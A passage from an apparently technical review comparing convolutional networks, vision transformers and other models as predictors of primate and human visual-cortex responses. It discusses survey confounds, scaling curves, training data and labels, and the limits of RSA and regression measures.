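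These surveys are observational, because nobody assigned architectures to training sets at random. Newer networks tend to be larger, learn from more images and use newer training methods, which makes the effect of architecture hard to isolate. The problem is acute for vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches should exchange information, because many learned from much larger collections of images than older convolutional networks did.

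A hypothetical survey of 20 networks shows how this can mislead. In this example, only the training images affect the score.

| Architecture | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on a larger collection | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 8 networks, 0.50 each | 2 networks, 0.60 each | 0.52 |
| Transformer | 2 networks, 0.50 each | 8 networks, 0.60 each | 0.58 |

Transformers appear 0.06 better, although architecture made no difference. Comparing the two architectures within one column removes this error, because each column is a matched subset, a group of networks that differ in only one respect.

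Matching models controls only for differences researchers know about. Developers choose the learning rate, training length and image augmentation to suit each architecture, so two networks "trained on ImageNet" may have learned quite differently.

### Nine convolutional networks and human IT

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, surveyed nine convolutional networks that had all learned to sort nearly the same 1.2 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Their architectures varied widely, from 8 to 201 layers and from 1.24 million to 138 million weights. The brain data were fMRI responses of 24 people to 62 pictures of faces, bodies, objects and places.

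The researchers used RSA to compare trained and untrained versions of each network with human IT. To make the untrained versions, they replaced the weights in each layer with random numbers that had the same mean and spread as the trained weights. The untrained versions therefore kept a little information from training.

Storrs and colleagues also tested each version with and without fitting to the brain data. As in Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's study, fitting helps a network that has the right features in the wrong proportions. Storrs and colleagues imagine two models of V1 that both have filters for every orientation. One has equal numbers of each, while most of the other's units are tuned to a single orientation. Because of this difference in proportions, the two models differ in which images they represent as similar, even though they contain the same features.

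To adjust the proportions, the researchers reduced each layer to 100 principal components, the independent directions along which its responses varied most across 3,020 other photographs. Each component *k* gives its own table of distances *D*ₖ between the 62 pictures. The fitted table for the layer is

*D* = Σ *w*ₖ*D*ₖ,

where the weights *w*ₖ cannot be negative. A second step combined the layers of a network in the same way. The weights came from one group of people and pictures, and the scores came from other people and other pictures.

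The table gives the average share of explainable variance in human IT. The second step, weighting whole layers, applied to every entry.

| Networks | Components not fitted | Components fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12% | 21% |
| Trained | 19% or 21% (the paper gives both) | 48% |

Training or fitting alone raised the score a little, and together they quadrupled it. Learning to name objects evidently gave the networks features that matter in IT, but not in the proportions found there. Fitting helped the untrained networks less, presumably because they lacked many of those features.

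Differences between the architectures mostly disappeared after fitting. Before fitting, eight of the 36 pairs of trained networks differed by more than the study's estimate of the variation between people, but none did afterward. Neither depth nor accuracy on ImageNet predicted the match to IT. MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, had the lowest score when untrained and unfitted, and the highest when trained and fitted.

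The one sign that architecture mattered was that, before the components were fitted, networks that matched IT better with random weights also tended to match it better after training, with a correlation of 0.49. With fitting, the correlation fell to 0.07. Nine networks are too few to estimate such a correlation well, and the fitting may be flexible enough to hide real differences.

All nine networks pass signals forward through many layers of local filters. Storrs and colleagues conclude that these shared properties matter more than the differences between the networks. That is plausible, but their survey could not test whether the shared properties are necessary, because every network had them.

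Convolutional networks also share some failures. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks and the human brain*, compared 14 of them with human fMRI responses using RSA. Some networks fully captured how lower visual areas represent real-world objects, but none did so for higher areas. None fully captured how either lower or higher areas represent artificial objects. The results were similar across architectures and types of training, and adding recurrence did not help.

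### Networks without convolution

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2021), in *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, tested 72 models on fMRI data from 16 visual regions. The set included vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which do not use convolution. MLP-Mixers instead use small fully connected networks to combine information first between image patches and then within each patch. The absence of convolution made very little difference to how well a model predicted brain responses, but the training task had a clear effect. Networks that learned to categorise images, or learned from images without labels, did relatively well in every region.

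In 2024, Conwell and four co-authors published a larger survey, which made controlled comparisons among 224 models. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain responses about equally well when other factors were held constant. According to the summary in *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026), the variety of images a model was trained on had the most consistent influence on how well it predicted those responses.

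The value of a set of training images depends on more than its size. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* (2024) describes a matched comparison with two similar convolutional architectures, ResNet50 and ResNeXt, and four training sets.

| Training set | Size |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 million photographs of objects |
| Places365 | 1.8 million photographs of places |
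| CLIP | 400 million images with text |
| Instagram | 3.5 billion images |

Networks trained on ImageNet predicted neurons' responses significantly better than those trained on the other sets, even though the Instagram set had 3,500 times as many images. The training task also varied, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the images. CLIP, for instance, learns to match images with their captions.

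*A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) suggests why a more varied set of training images might not help. ImageNet mostly shows objects close up and near the centre of the picture, which may be important for learning about objects. Adding faces and scenes could give a network richer features, but could also make it worse at predicting brain responses to pictures of single objects. The best training images may therefore depend on which images the brain experiment used.

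Höfling and colleagues tested 47 models on fMRI data from ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. Two of the best models were versions of CLIP, one convolutional and one a vision transformer. Both had learned from the same 400 million pairs of images and text, so comparing them shows the effect of architecture, which was small.

But very different models also had similar scores. The V-JEPA 2 family, which learned from unlabelled videos, came first overall. CLIP was close behind, as was a transformer trained to work out the three-dimensional layout of a scene from several views.

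To decide which models were effectively tied with the best one, Höfling and colleagues repeatedly drew ten people at random from their ten participants, allowing repeats, and recalculated the best model's average score. They counted a model as tied if its own average fell within the middle 95 per cent of these recalculated averages. Most brain regions had several tied models. With linear predictivity, the best models also predicted a person's brain responses at least as well as another person's brain did. Smaller effects of architecture are hard to detect when scores are this close to the test's limit, so the ties are only weak evidence that architecture has no effect.

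### When better recognition stops helping

In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) found that more accurate modern networks were worse at predicting IT, although the 2014 studies had suggested that predictions would keep improving with accuracy. They found this first in three sets of recordings on Brain-Score and then in a separate test of 135 networks.

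The separate test used recordings from two monkeys that each saw 14 natural photographs. The monkeys looked at a fixed point while each photograph appeared in many positions, so the researchers could map how strongly neurons responded to every part of it. ConvNeXt Tiny, with 74.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, predicted these responses as well as a much larger network with 84.9 per cent. Vision transformers, extra training data, learning without labels and adversarial training all failed to remove the trade-off.

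The maps suggested a reason. The neurons responded to faces, some other objects, and surroundings that usually go with a face, while the best-fitting units in highly accurate networks often responded strongly to the background. Backgrounds can help identify an object in a photograph, so relying on them may make a network more accurate but less like IT.

In 2025, Linsley and colleagues extended the survey to hundreds of models from the public TIMM library. About 30 per cent matched human accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per picture, and four exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted IT only about as well as MobileNetV3 from 2019. On Brain-Score's main IT recordings, models with roughly 70 per cent accuracy fit best, explaining about half of the neural variance.

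Linsley and colleagues divided the TIMM models at the turning point and used analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the variation in a score is associated with each factor. Among the less accurate models, those with higher accuracy and more training data fitted IT better. Among the more accurate models, no design choice explained the differences in fit. The choices included architecture type, number of layers, number of weights, input size and training data diversity.

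This result does not rule out that some of those choices matter, because the analysis can detect a factor's effect only if the models vary enough in that factor, and independently enough of the others. The most accurate models are often both large and trained on large datasets, so the effects of model size and training set size are hard to separate. The mapped recordings also came from regions selected for their response to faces, which are not an ImageNet category. But the choice of regions is unlikely to explain the decline, because the same decline appeared in the Brain-Score recordings.

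It is still unclear whether the fit declines. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) found that alignment levelled off in a controlled set of more than 600 models, and that networks trained elsewhere followed the same curves. Either way, making a network more accurate no longer makes it a much better model of IT.

In the 2023 study, the researchers also trained six networks of several types both to name objects and to rely on the same parts of the picture as people did. The data on people came from an online game called ClickMe, whose players had marked the parts of about 200,000 photographs that they considered important for recognising the object. The six networks predicted IT significantly better than the best of the other models.

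The researchers concluded that training methods and data are a bigger problem than architecture. The experiment does show that existing architectures can match IT better than they usually do, but the improvement came from information about human behaviour, which ordinary photographs do not contain. The networks still explained only 50 to 60 per cent of the variance, and the experiment did not test whether a different architecture would also improve the fit.

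### Dimensions that different networks share

If such different networks predict the brain about equally well, they may have learned some of the same things. Chen and Bonner (2025) tested this in *Universal dimensions of visual representation* by comparing more than 200,000 individual dimensions of the networks' responses. Each dimension is one principal component of a layer.

For each dimension, they measured how well a weighted sum of another network's responses could predict it on held-out images. They repeated this for every other network in the same set and took the median:

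universality = median(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₘ),

where *r*ⱼ is the correlation between the predicted and actual values when network *j* makes the prediction. If four networks give 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the universality is 0.8. The mean would be 0.65, because one unusual network would pull it down.

The study measured the brain similarity of each network dimension by predicting it from fMRI responses and averaging the correlations. The responses came from eight people who had all seen the same 872 photographs. Most surveys predict the brain responses from the network, so a network can do well if a few of its features are useful. Predicting the network's dimensions from the brain responses also showed which dimensions have no counterpart in the brain.

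Chen and Bonner ran the analysis on four sets of networks. The last two columns give the rank correlation between universality and brain similarity, before and after controlling for each component's rank by variance. This control is necessary because the components that vary most may be easier to predict from any source.

| What varied within the set | Networks | Dimensions | Correlation | With control |
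|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Random weights, no training | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most dimensions in the trained networks appeared in only one network, and the brain responses predicted them poorly. A small number were both widely shared and highly similar to the brain. Hardly any were similar to the brain but limited to a few networks. More dimensions of this kind would be expected if learning them required a particular architecture or task.

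The untrained networks had the highest correlation, even though the dimensions they shared had much lower brain similarity than those that trained networks shared. This is possible because a rank correlation measures only whether the two scores rise together, not how high the scores are.

They also represented different things. Chen and Bonner used RSA to compare the 100 most universal dimensions near the end of the networks trained on different tasks with the meanings of captions that people had written for the photographs. The correlation was 0.37, compared with zero for the 100 least universal dimensions. The most universal dimensions of the untrained networks mainly represented broad changes in brightness, and their correlation with the captions was 0.05.

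A few shared dimensions were enough to account for a network's overall match to the brain. When Chen and Bonner kept only the ten or even the five most universal dimensions of each trained network, its RSA score tended to rise slightly. Storrs and colleagues had found something similar when they reduced each layer to 100 equally weighted components, which raised the correlation with human IT by about a quarter. In that comparison, only the weights on whole layers were fitted to brain data.

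### Data, common architecture or neither

Chen and Bonner's results are evidence against explanations that depend on one particular architecture. In the set with varied architectures, which included convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, all the networks had the shared dimensions. Networks with random weights did not have these dimensions, so training must have produced them.

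It is less clear that the training images fully explain the shared dimensions. The networks in each trained set had all learned from the same image collection, which could have produced the dimensions they shared. Chen and Bonner made a preliminary check with four of Konkle and Alvarez's networks, which had the same architecture and objective but had learned from different collections, including objects, faces and places. These networks also shared dimensions, which were again the most similar to the brain. The dimensions therefore don't seem to depend on ImageNet in particular, though they may depend on something common to all natural photographs.

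This result can be reconciled with the 2024 survey by Conwell and his co-authors, in which visual diet had the most consistent effect. Most collections of photographs may teach the shared dimensions, while some teach them better or also teach other useful features. Chen and Bonner note that the networks in each set still differed considerably in how well they matched the brain.

Shared architectural features could also contribute. Transformers and MLP-Mixers lack convolution in the usual sense, but they share many weights across image patches and, like convolutional networks, have many layers. A survey restricted to such networks cannot show what would happen without those features. Chen and Bonner's method also discards spatial information, because it keeps only each feature's largest response across the image. This makes it possible to compare very different networks, but removes much of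 what local connections might affect.

A third possibility is that the measures favour certain features. *Representation Biases* (2026) describes how networks can represent some features much more strongly than others for reasons such as how simple or common the features are. These biases occur in both convolutional networks and transformers and can distort comparisons with brains. If the same features account for most of the variance in different networks, those features will dominate RSA scores even when the networks also represent many others.

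Chen and Bonner partly addressed this concern by controlling for the order of variance. This roughly halved the correlation between universality and brain similarity in two of the three trained sets, so variance accounts for much of the relationship. But a correlation of at least 0.29 remained in every set, and some of the highest-variance components were not widely shared.

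## Training experiments that vary architecture and data separately

Researchers can avoid many of the problems of surveys by training their own networks. They can train every architecture on the same images, then repeat the training with fewer images, different images or different labels. No study has held everything else constant, but these experiments separate the effects of architecture and training data much better than surveys do.

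### Six hundred networks and two curves

In the largest experiment of this kind, Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks from scratch, using six families: AlexNet, ResNet, EfficientNet (convolutional networks designed to need little computation), ConvNeXt, the recurrent CORnet-S, and vision transformers. Size varied widely within most families. For example, the 33 modified versions of ResNet18 included some with a sixteenth of the usual number of channels and some with four times the usual number.

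The training images came from ImageNet or from EcoSet, a collection of more than 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Some networks were trained on a whole collection, and others on 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 images per category. Gokce and Schrimpf measured linear predictivity for V1, V2, V4 and IT using Brain-Score's macaque recordings. They also measured behavioural alignment, or how closely a network's pattern of confusions between objects matches that of primates. They divided every score by its noise ceiling.

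To describe how alignment grows with training, they fitted curves to the misalignment, which is 1 minus the score:

misalignment = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−α).

Here *C* is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, in units of 10¹³. The constant *E* is the misalignment that would remain with unlimited compute, and α sets how quickly the rest disappears. Subtracting the fitted curves from 1 gives

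neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 · *C*^(−0.16),

behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 · *C*^(−0.06).

For a training run of 10¹⁹ operations, *C* is 10⁶ and *C*^(−0.16) is about 0.11. Neural alignment is then 0.48 − 0.55 × 0.11, or 0.42. The table gives results for other amounts of compute.

| Operations | *C* | Neural alignment | Behavioural alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 10⁴ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10¹⁹ | 10⁶ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
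| 10²¹ | 10⁸ | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 10²³ | 10¹⁰ | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute closes about half of the remaining gap between neural alignment and its limit of 0.48, so each increase adds about half as much alignment as the one before. The curve for behavioural alignment has no limit below 1, but it approaches 1 very slowly. Reaching 0.9 would take about 10³² operations, far more than any network in the experiment used, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested. It is more certain that, within the tested range, behavioural alignment was still improving when neural alignment had almost stopped improving.

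Networks trained without labels, using SimCLR, showed the same pattern. So did 94 networks trained by other developers, some on much larger datasets. The plateau therefore doesn't seem to result from category labels or from the limited size of ImageNet.

### More images or more weights

Compute can pay for a larger network or for more training images. To compare the two, Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a second formula:

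misalignment = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of images the network sees during training. The second term is the penalty for having too small a network, and the third is the penalty for having too few images. If one of them is large, reducing the other achieves little.

According to the fitted values, the best way to use a growing compute budget *C* is to increase the number of images as *C*^0.7 and the number of weights as *C*^0.3. With 100 times the compute, that means about 25 times as many images and four times as many weights.

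The predicted plateau in neural alignment is also slightly higher for adding images than for enlarging the network. Enlarging the network while training on all the images gives a predicted plateau of 0.44. Adding images gives 0.46 with ImageNet and 0.48 with EcoSet.

### Architecture matters most when images are scarce

ResNets and EfficientNets had fairly high neural alignment even before training, and it rose steadily as they were trained on more images. ConvNeXts and vision transformers started lower and barely improved until the training set was fairly large. Gokce and Schrimpf had to add a constant to their formula to describe this flat start. CORnet-S scored higher than the feedforward convolutional networks and the transformers when images were scarce. As the training sets grew, the scores of all the families converged.

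The sample-size theorems suggested this pattern, and Gokce and Schrimpf interpret their results similarly. They regard convolution and recurrence as strong inductive biases, and think training on a large dataset makes up for not having them.

Extra compute improved alignment least in V1, progressively more in V2, V4 and IT, and most for behaviour. The choice of pictures might have contributed to this order, because the V1 and V2 recordings used textures while the V4 and IT recordings used objects. But a later analysis found a similar order in macaque recordings that used the same photographs for three areas. Across ImageNet-trained networks, the correlation between accuracy and alignment was 0.62 in V1, 0.78 in V4 and 0.82 in IT.

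### The problem of ConvNeXt

ConvNeXt does not fit this interpretation well. It is a convolutional network that borrows several features from transformers, such as dividing the image into patches at the start. It behaved like the transformers rather than like ResNet, which suggests that convolution alone is not enough to produce the early lead. Gokce and Schrimpf place it among the architectures with weaker inductive biases, but their experiment does not show which of its differences from ResNet is responsible for the different result.

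The networks' training recipes also differed. ResNet, EfficientNet, AlexNet and CORnet-S all used one recipe, with 100 passes through the training images, while ConvNeXts and vision transformers used their own developers' recipes. The two groups that differed in early alignment therefore also differed in recipe, and a recipe that suits a million images may work badly with a few thousand.

A small training set also meant a short training run. The standard recipe updates a network's weights after every 512 images. With one image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, 100 passes through the set produce about 200 updates, compared with roughly 250,000 for the full collection. Low scores with few images could therefore reflect too few images, too little training on them, or both. Training much longer on the small sets would help separate these explanations.

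The training recipe cannot explain the gap between ConvNeXt and ResNet that existed before training. But the two networks also differ in normalisation and starting weights, and an untrained network's score can depend on both. In *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, changing only the type of normalisation affected how well untrained versions of AlexNet matched the brain, particularly in early visual cortex.

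The training objective can also affect how quickly alignment improves. Gokce and Schrimpf trained a small vision transformer and a ResNet50 with labels and with two methods that don't use labels. The transformer needed many more training steps to reach the same alignment with labels than without them, while the ResNet50 improved at a similar rate with all three methods. The transformers' slow start was therefore partly due to combining that architecture with training on labels.

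The comparison between the curves is also less even than it looks, because Gokce and Schrimpf fitted most of them without the ConvNeXts and vision transformers trained on fewer than 300 images per category, the runs in which those two architectures did worst. Training ResNets with ConvNeXt's recipe, and ConvNeXts with ResNet's, would better test how much of the early lead comes from the architecture.

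### Eight sets of brain recordings

Brain-Score's recordings come from a few macaques viewing fairly artificial pictures. To test whether the results generalize, Gokce and colleagues evaluated the same collection of networks on eight datasets in 2026. Three came from electrodes in macaques and two from human fMRI. The other three used electroencephalography (EEG) or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measure electrical or magnetic signals outside the head and show when activity occurs more precisely than where.

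Alignment levelled off in all eight datasets, even for networks that other developers had trained on as many as 2.2 billion images. Adding training images again helped more than adding weights. CORnet-S had high average alignment after very little training. Vision transformers had lower alignment at that stage, but some overtook CORnet-S when trained on enough images.

The plateau is therefore not limited to one laboratory's recordings. But the study reused the 2025 networks, so it also cannot show whether the transformers started slowly because of their architecture or because of their training recipes.

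The researchers also repeated the analysis with RSA. The trends were similar but weaker when every unit counted equally, and clearer when they first fitted the units to the brain responses. They used the layers that had done best with regression, which may have put ordinary RSA at a disadvantage.

Linsley and colleagues reported that IT fit declined among very accurate networks. In these experiments, average alignment still rose with accuracy among ImageNet-trained networks with at least 40 per cent accuracy (correlation 0.67), though less steeply than among weaker networks. This doesn't rule out a decline among the best networks, because those between 40 per cent and the turning point of about 70 per cent could produce a positive correlation on their own.

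The height of a plateau depends on the brain data as well as on the networks. Gokce and colleagues varied how many images and brain responses they used to fit the regression, and this affected alignment more than anything else in the study. Scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images, and for four of the datasets the fitted curves rose towards perfect alignment. The same network could score higher if researchers had more recordings to fit the regression, so a limit such as 0.48 does not mean that a network captures 48 per cent of what the brain does.

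### Fine-tuning on brain responses

None of those networks had been trained on brain data. Gokce and colleagues next tested whether such training could raise alignment above the plateau. They first fitted a regression to predict the recordings from a trained network's activations, and froze the regression's weights. They then adjusted the network's weights to make the predictions more accurate, alternating between training on brain data and ordinary ImageNet training so that the network would still recognise objects.

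Fine-tuning raised a small vision transformer's average alignment from 0.529 to 0.535 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. A large transformer's alignment rose from 0.539 to 0.547. Fine-tuning on one dataset usually improved predictions for others too, even those made with a different recording method. When the researchers shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images, alignment fell, so the gains depended on information about how brains respond to images.

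ResNet50 and a ConvNeXt of similar size gained little from fine-tuning, and their scores often fell. Gokce and colleagues suggest that a transformer's more flexible features adapt more easily to brain data. If so, the weak inductive bias that hurts transformers early in training helps them later.

They also conclude that the plateau reflects the usual training signal and not just a fixed limit of the architecture. The direction of the results supports this, and the gains were still increasing with the largest sets of recordings available. But a rise of 0.006 is very small. Replacing the separate regression for each person with a more flexible one, partly shared between people, raised the average over six datasets from 0.516 to 0.527 without changing the network.

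### Two encoders and two decoders

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, June 2026) compares convolution with a transformer in image-captioning models trained on identical data. It treats each model as an encoder, which turns the picture into a description of 196 patches, and a decoder, which writes the caption one word at a time. For each word, the decoder gives every patch an attention weight that determines how much the patch influences the choice of word.

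The researchers combined two encoders, a convolutional ResNet-101 and a vision transformer, with two decoders. One decoder was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which keeps a running summary of the words so far. The other was a transformer. They trained all four combinations on the same captions with the same settings, then compared the models' attention weights with the eye movements of 49 people who looked at 200 pictures. Some described the scene, and others said what a person in the picture was paying attention to.

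The table gives each model's match to human gaze as a percentage of how well people matched one another.

| Encoder | Decoder | Describing the scene | Judging a person's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | LSTM | 89% | 89% |
| Convolutional | Transformer | 60% | 74% |
| Vision transformer | LSTM | 83% | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Transformer | 47% | 57% |

Decoder choice accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in these scores and encoder choice for 9 per cent. The LSTM's lead is less impressive than it looks, because the score was a rank correlation and an almost flat attention map can still score well. The LSTM spread its attention almost evenly over all 196 patches, while people concentrated on the equivalent of about 20.

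When the researchers used the attention weights to predict fMRI responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset, the convolutional encoder did better with either decoder, and the choice of decoder made no difference on average. This is some evidence that convolution keeps an advantage after training when the captions and settings are the same.

It is not directly comparable with the scaling studies, though. Attention maps show where a model takes its information from, whereas linear predictivity is normally calculated from the features themselves. Both encoders had also been trained on ImageNet before the captions were introduced, so only the later part of their training was identical. The vision transformer had twice as many parameters as the ResNet, and the transformer decoders were larger than the LSTMs, so differences in size could account for some of the results.

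### One family of transformers, three kinds of image

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, varied network size, training length and the type of training images. All their networks belonged to DINOv3, a family of vision transformers that learn without labels. The architectures therefore differed only in size, and the study did not test the effect of convolution.

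The researchers predicted eight people's fMRI responses to everyday scenes and four people's MEG responses to objects. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual fMRI responses for four networks trained on the same 1.7 billion images.

| Weights | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

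These correlations are low partly because they include many voxels outside the visual areas. Larger networks did reliably better, mainly in regions far from V1, but a network with fifty times as many weights scored only 0.011 higher. Training made more difference, raising the average from 0.03 to 0.09 in a separate analysis of a network with 7 billion weights. The two analyses evidently averaged the scores differently, since the largest network would otherwise be the worst, so scores cannot safely be compared between them.

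Raugel and colleagues also tested whether the order of a network's layers matches the order of processing in the brain. They measured whether deeper layers best predict regions further from V1 and whether they best predict later MEG responses. After training, the correlations were about 0.4 for distance and 0.96 for time. Before training, both were negative, so the deepest layers of the random network tended to match the brain's earliest responses. Evidently, this transformer needed training as well as stacked layers to develop a brain-like order of processing.

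The network reached half of its final average score after about 2 per cent of its training. Its scores for V1 and V2 reached their halfway points sooner than its scores for regions in the prefrontal cortex, and the correlation between a region's halfway point and its distance from V1 was 0.91. Gokce and Schrimpf's larger gains in higher areas fit this pattern, even though they used other networks and macaque recordings.

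The regions that took longest to reach their halfway points were also those that expand most between infancy and adulthood, and Raugel and colleagues suggest that the network's training may parallel human development. This evidence is weaker because many properties of the cortex change gradually from back to front, and anything that follows the same gradient will correlate with the halfway points.

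To compare image types, Raugel and colleagues trained three networks with 300 million weights each, one on 10 million everyday photographs, one on 10 million satellite images and one on 10 million microscope images of cells. All three matched the brain better after training than before it. The researchers conclude that some simple statistics shared by all three kinds of image are enough to begin forming the features found in early visual areas.

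The network trained on ordinary photographs did best on all three measures, and it led even in V1. One explanation is that human brains have learned from similar scenes. Another is that the test pictures were also ordinary photographs, which the other two networks were not trained on. A network may respond poorly to pictures unlike those it was trained on, whether or not its features resemble the brain's. Brain recordings from people looking at satellite images would help distinguish these explanations.

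### Objects, places and faces

Less extreme changes to the training images may matter much less. Konkle and Alvarez trained versions of AlexNet without labels, using a method similar to SimCLR. The network receives five altered views of each photograph and learns to tell that photograph apart from other recent ones. Because this method uses no labels, they could change the images without also changing the task.

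Konkle and Alvarez compared networks trained on different images with fMRI responses to two sets of pictures. The baseline network was trained on ImageNet, and the others on a second collection of objects, on places, on faces, or on a mixture of all three. The comparison used a form of representational similarity analysis (RSA) that first fits the network's units to each voxel. On average, the scores differed from the baseline's by less than 0.044. Training on a mixture with three times as many pictures brought no clear benefit.

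Only the network trained solely on faces did clearly worse at predicting how later visual areas respond to objects shown at different angles. But in the most anterior area, it matched the responses to 72 everyday objects as well as the baseline did. Training on faces alone apparently teaches a network many features that are useful for other objects.

The measure may have hidden some differences. Konkle and Alvarez note that fitting the units to each voxel also greatly improved the scores of untrained networks, so the method may be too flexible. None of the training sets produced networks that came close to explaining the most anterior area's responses to the 72 objects. The networks trained on ImageNet explained 32 per cent of the explainable variance in those responses, compared with 94 per cent in the area's responses to pictures of objects at different angles. The choice of test pictures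 therefore mattered far more than the choice of training pictures.

Gokce and Schrimpf found larger effects when they trained ResNet18 on several labelled datasets. Training on 11 million images in more than 10,000 categories produced about the alignment that the ImageNet and EcoSet curves predicted, while photographs of places produced less. Training on 1.2 million handwritten digits, about as many images as ImageNet contains, hardly changed alignment.

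The two studies' results for places differ, possibly because of the labels. A network can ignore many of the objects in a place if it only has to name the type of place, but not if it has to distinguish every photograph from every other. Switching to a different labelled collection changes both the images and the task, so Gokce and Schrimpf's comparison does not isolate the effect of the images. The studies also used different species and measures, which could explain some of the difference.

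### Eight categories instead of a thousand

Researchers can also keep the pictures and change only the labels. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (May 2026), Mehta and Bonner trained networks on the same ImageNet photographs using 2 to 64 broad categories instead of the usual 1,000.

The researchers took most of the labels from a network that had already been trained, such as CLIP. They calculated the principal components of its responses to all the photographs, then gave each photograph a 1 for every component on which it was above the median and a 0 for every component on which it was below. With three components, a photograph that is above the median on the first and third but below it on the second gets the label 101. Three components give 2³ = 8 possible labels, so each label carries at most three bits of information, compared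 with about ten for 1,000 categories.

The main network resembled AlexNet, and only the size of its last layer changed with the number of categories. In representational similarity analysis, networks trained on as few as eight categories matched macaque inferior temporal cortex and the human ventral stream as well as the 1,000-category network did, or better. The pattern also appeared in ResNet50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. Each of these architectures had its own training recipe, which stayed the same for every number of categories. The effect of the labels is therefore easier to isolate than the effect of architecture, because the architectures also differed in how they were trained.

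RSA may favour coarse labels because training on a few broad categories pushes the network's responses into well-separated groups, rather like those in IT. With ridge regression, the networks trained on eight categories predicted responses in the human ventral stream almost as well as the 1,000-category network, and those trained on 32 matched it. The advantage of coarse labels was therefore clearer with RSA.

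Broad categories did not always improve alignment. When Mehta and Bonner derived the labels from raw pixels, which mainly separated pictures by brightness and colour, alignment fell below that of an untrained network. These networks had the same architecture and training photographs as the others. Training on natural images is therefore not enough to make a network more like the later ventral stream, and a badly chosen task can make it less so.

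Labels taken from CLIP also carry knowledge from CLIP's much larger training set. To check whether such labels were necessary, Mehta and Bonner made eight categories by hand from three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these categories matched the human ventral stream about as well as the 1,000-category network, so labels from a trained network are not essential. But the researchers chose the three distinctions because earlier studies had found that they organise the ventral stream, so these labels also contained information about the brain.

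Training with coarse labels had its clearest advantage in predicting which objects people consider similar. The test used 4.7 million judgments in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. A network trained on eight categories derived from CLIP matched these judgments better than every pretrained network in the comparison, including CLIP itself. Networks trained on coarse categories with only 10,000 photographs also matched them better than the 1,000-category network, which was trained on about a million.

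The number of training categories made little difference to how well the networks matched early visual cortex. In people, the trained networks scored close to the untrained network, and in macaque V1 the untrained network matched the recordings best.

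## What a high brain-alignment score can and cannot show

Some of the studies above disagree because they measured different things. An untrained network matched V1 better or worse than a trained one depending on how the analysis prepared the brain data, and coarse labels improved alignment scores more under RSA than under regression. Many comparisons between architectures found similar scores, but this is only weak evidence that architecture makes no difference if the measure cannot distinguish the computations being compared.

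### Different features with the same score

Three networks with two units each show how such ties arise. In network A, one unit responds to vertical edges and the other to horizontal edges. In network B, the first unit responds to the sum of the two edge strengths and the second to the vertical strength minus the horizontal. Network C is like A, but its horizontal unit responds five times as strongly. A neuron's response is three times the vertical strength plus the horizontal strength.

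| Image | Network A | Network B | Network C | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0, 2 | 2, −2 | 0, 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3, 1 | 4, 2 | 3, 5 | 10 |

Regressions on A, B and C all predict the neuron perfectly, with weights of 3 and 1 for A, 2 and 1 for B, and 3 and 0.2 for C. The same would be true for any neuron that computes a weighted sum of the two edge strengths, because every weighted sum of one network's units is also a weighted sum of the units in each of the others. An unpenalised linear fit therefore gives all three networks the same score.

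RSA can distinguish C from A because image 3 is closer to image 1 (a distance of 1.4) than to image 4 (2.0) in A, but much closer to image 4 (2.0) than to image 1 (5.1) in C. It cannot distinguish B from A, because every distance in B is 1.41 times the corresponding distance in A. B has the same arrangement of images as A but with the axes pointing in other directions, which neither method takes into account.

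Ridge regression makes the tie less exact, because its penalty on large weights favours networks in which the useful combinations already vary strongly. But a layer in a real network has thousands of units, which gives the regression more freedom to combine them. In 2024 Conwell and his co-authors criticised the standard measures as too flexible for this reason. In the 2026 scaling study, the same networks scored higher when the regression was fitted to more images.

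### Known networks in place of the brain

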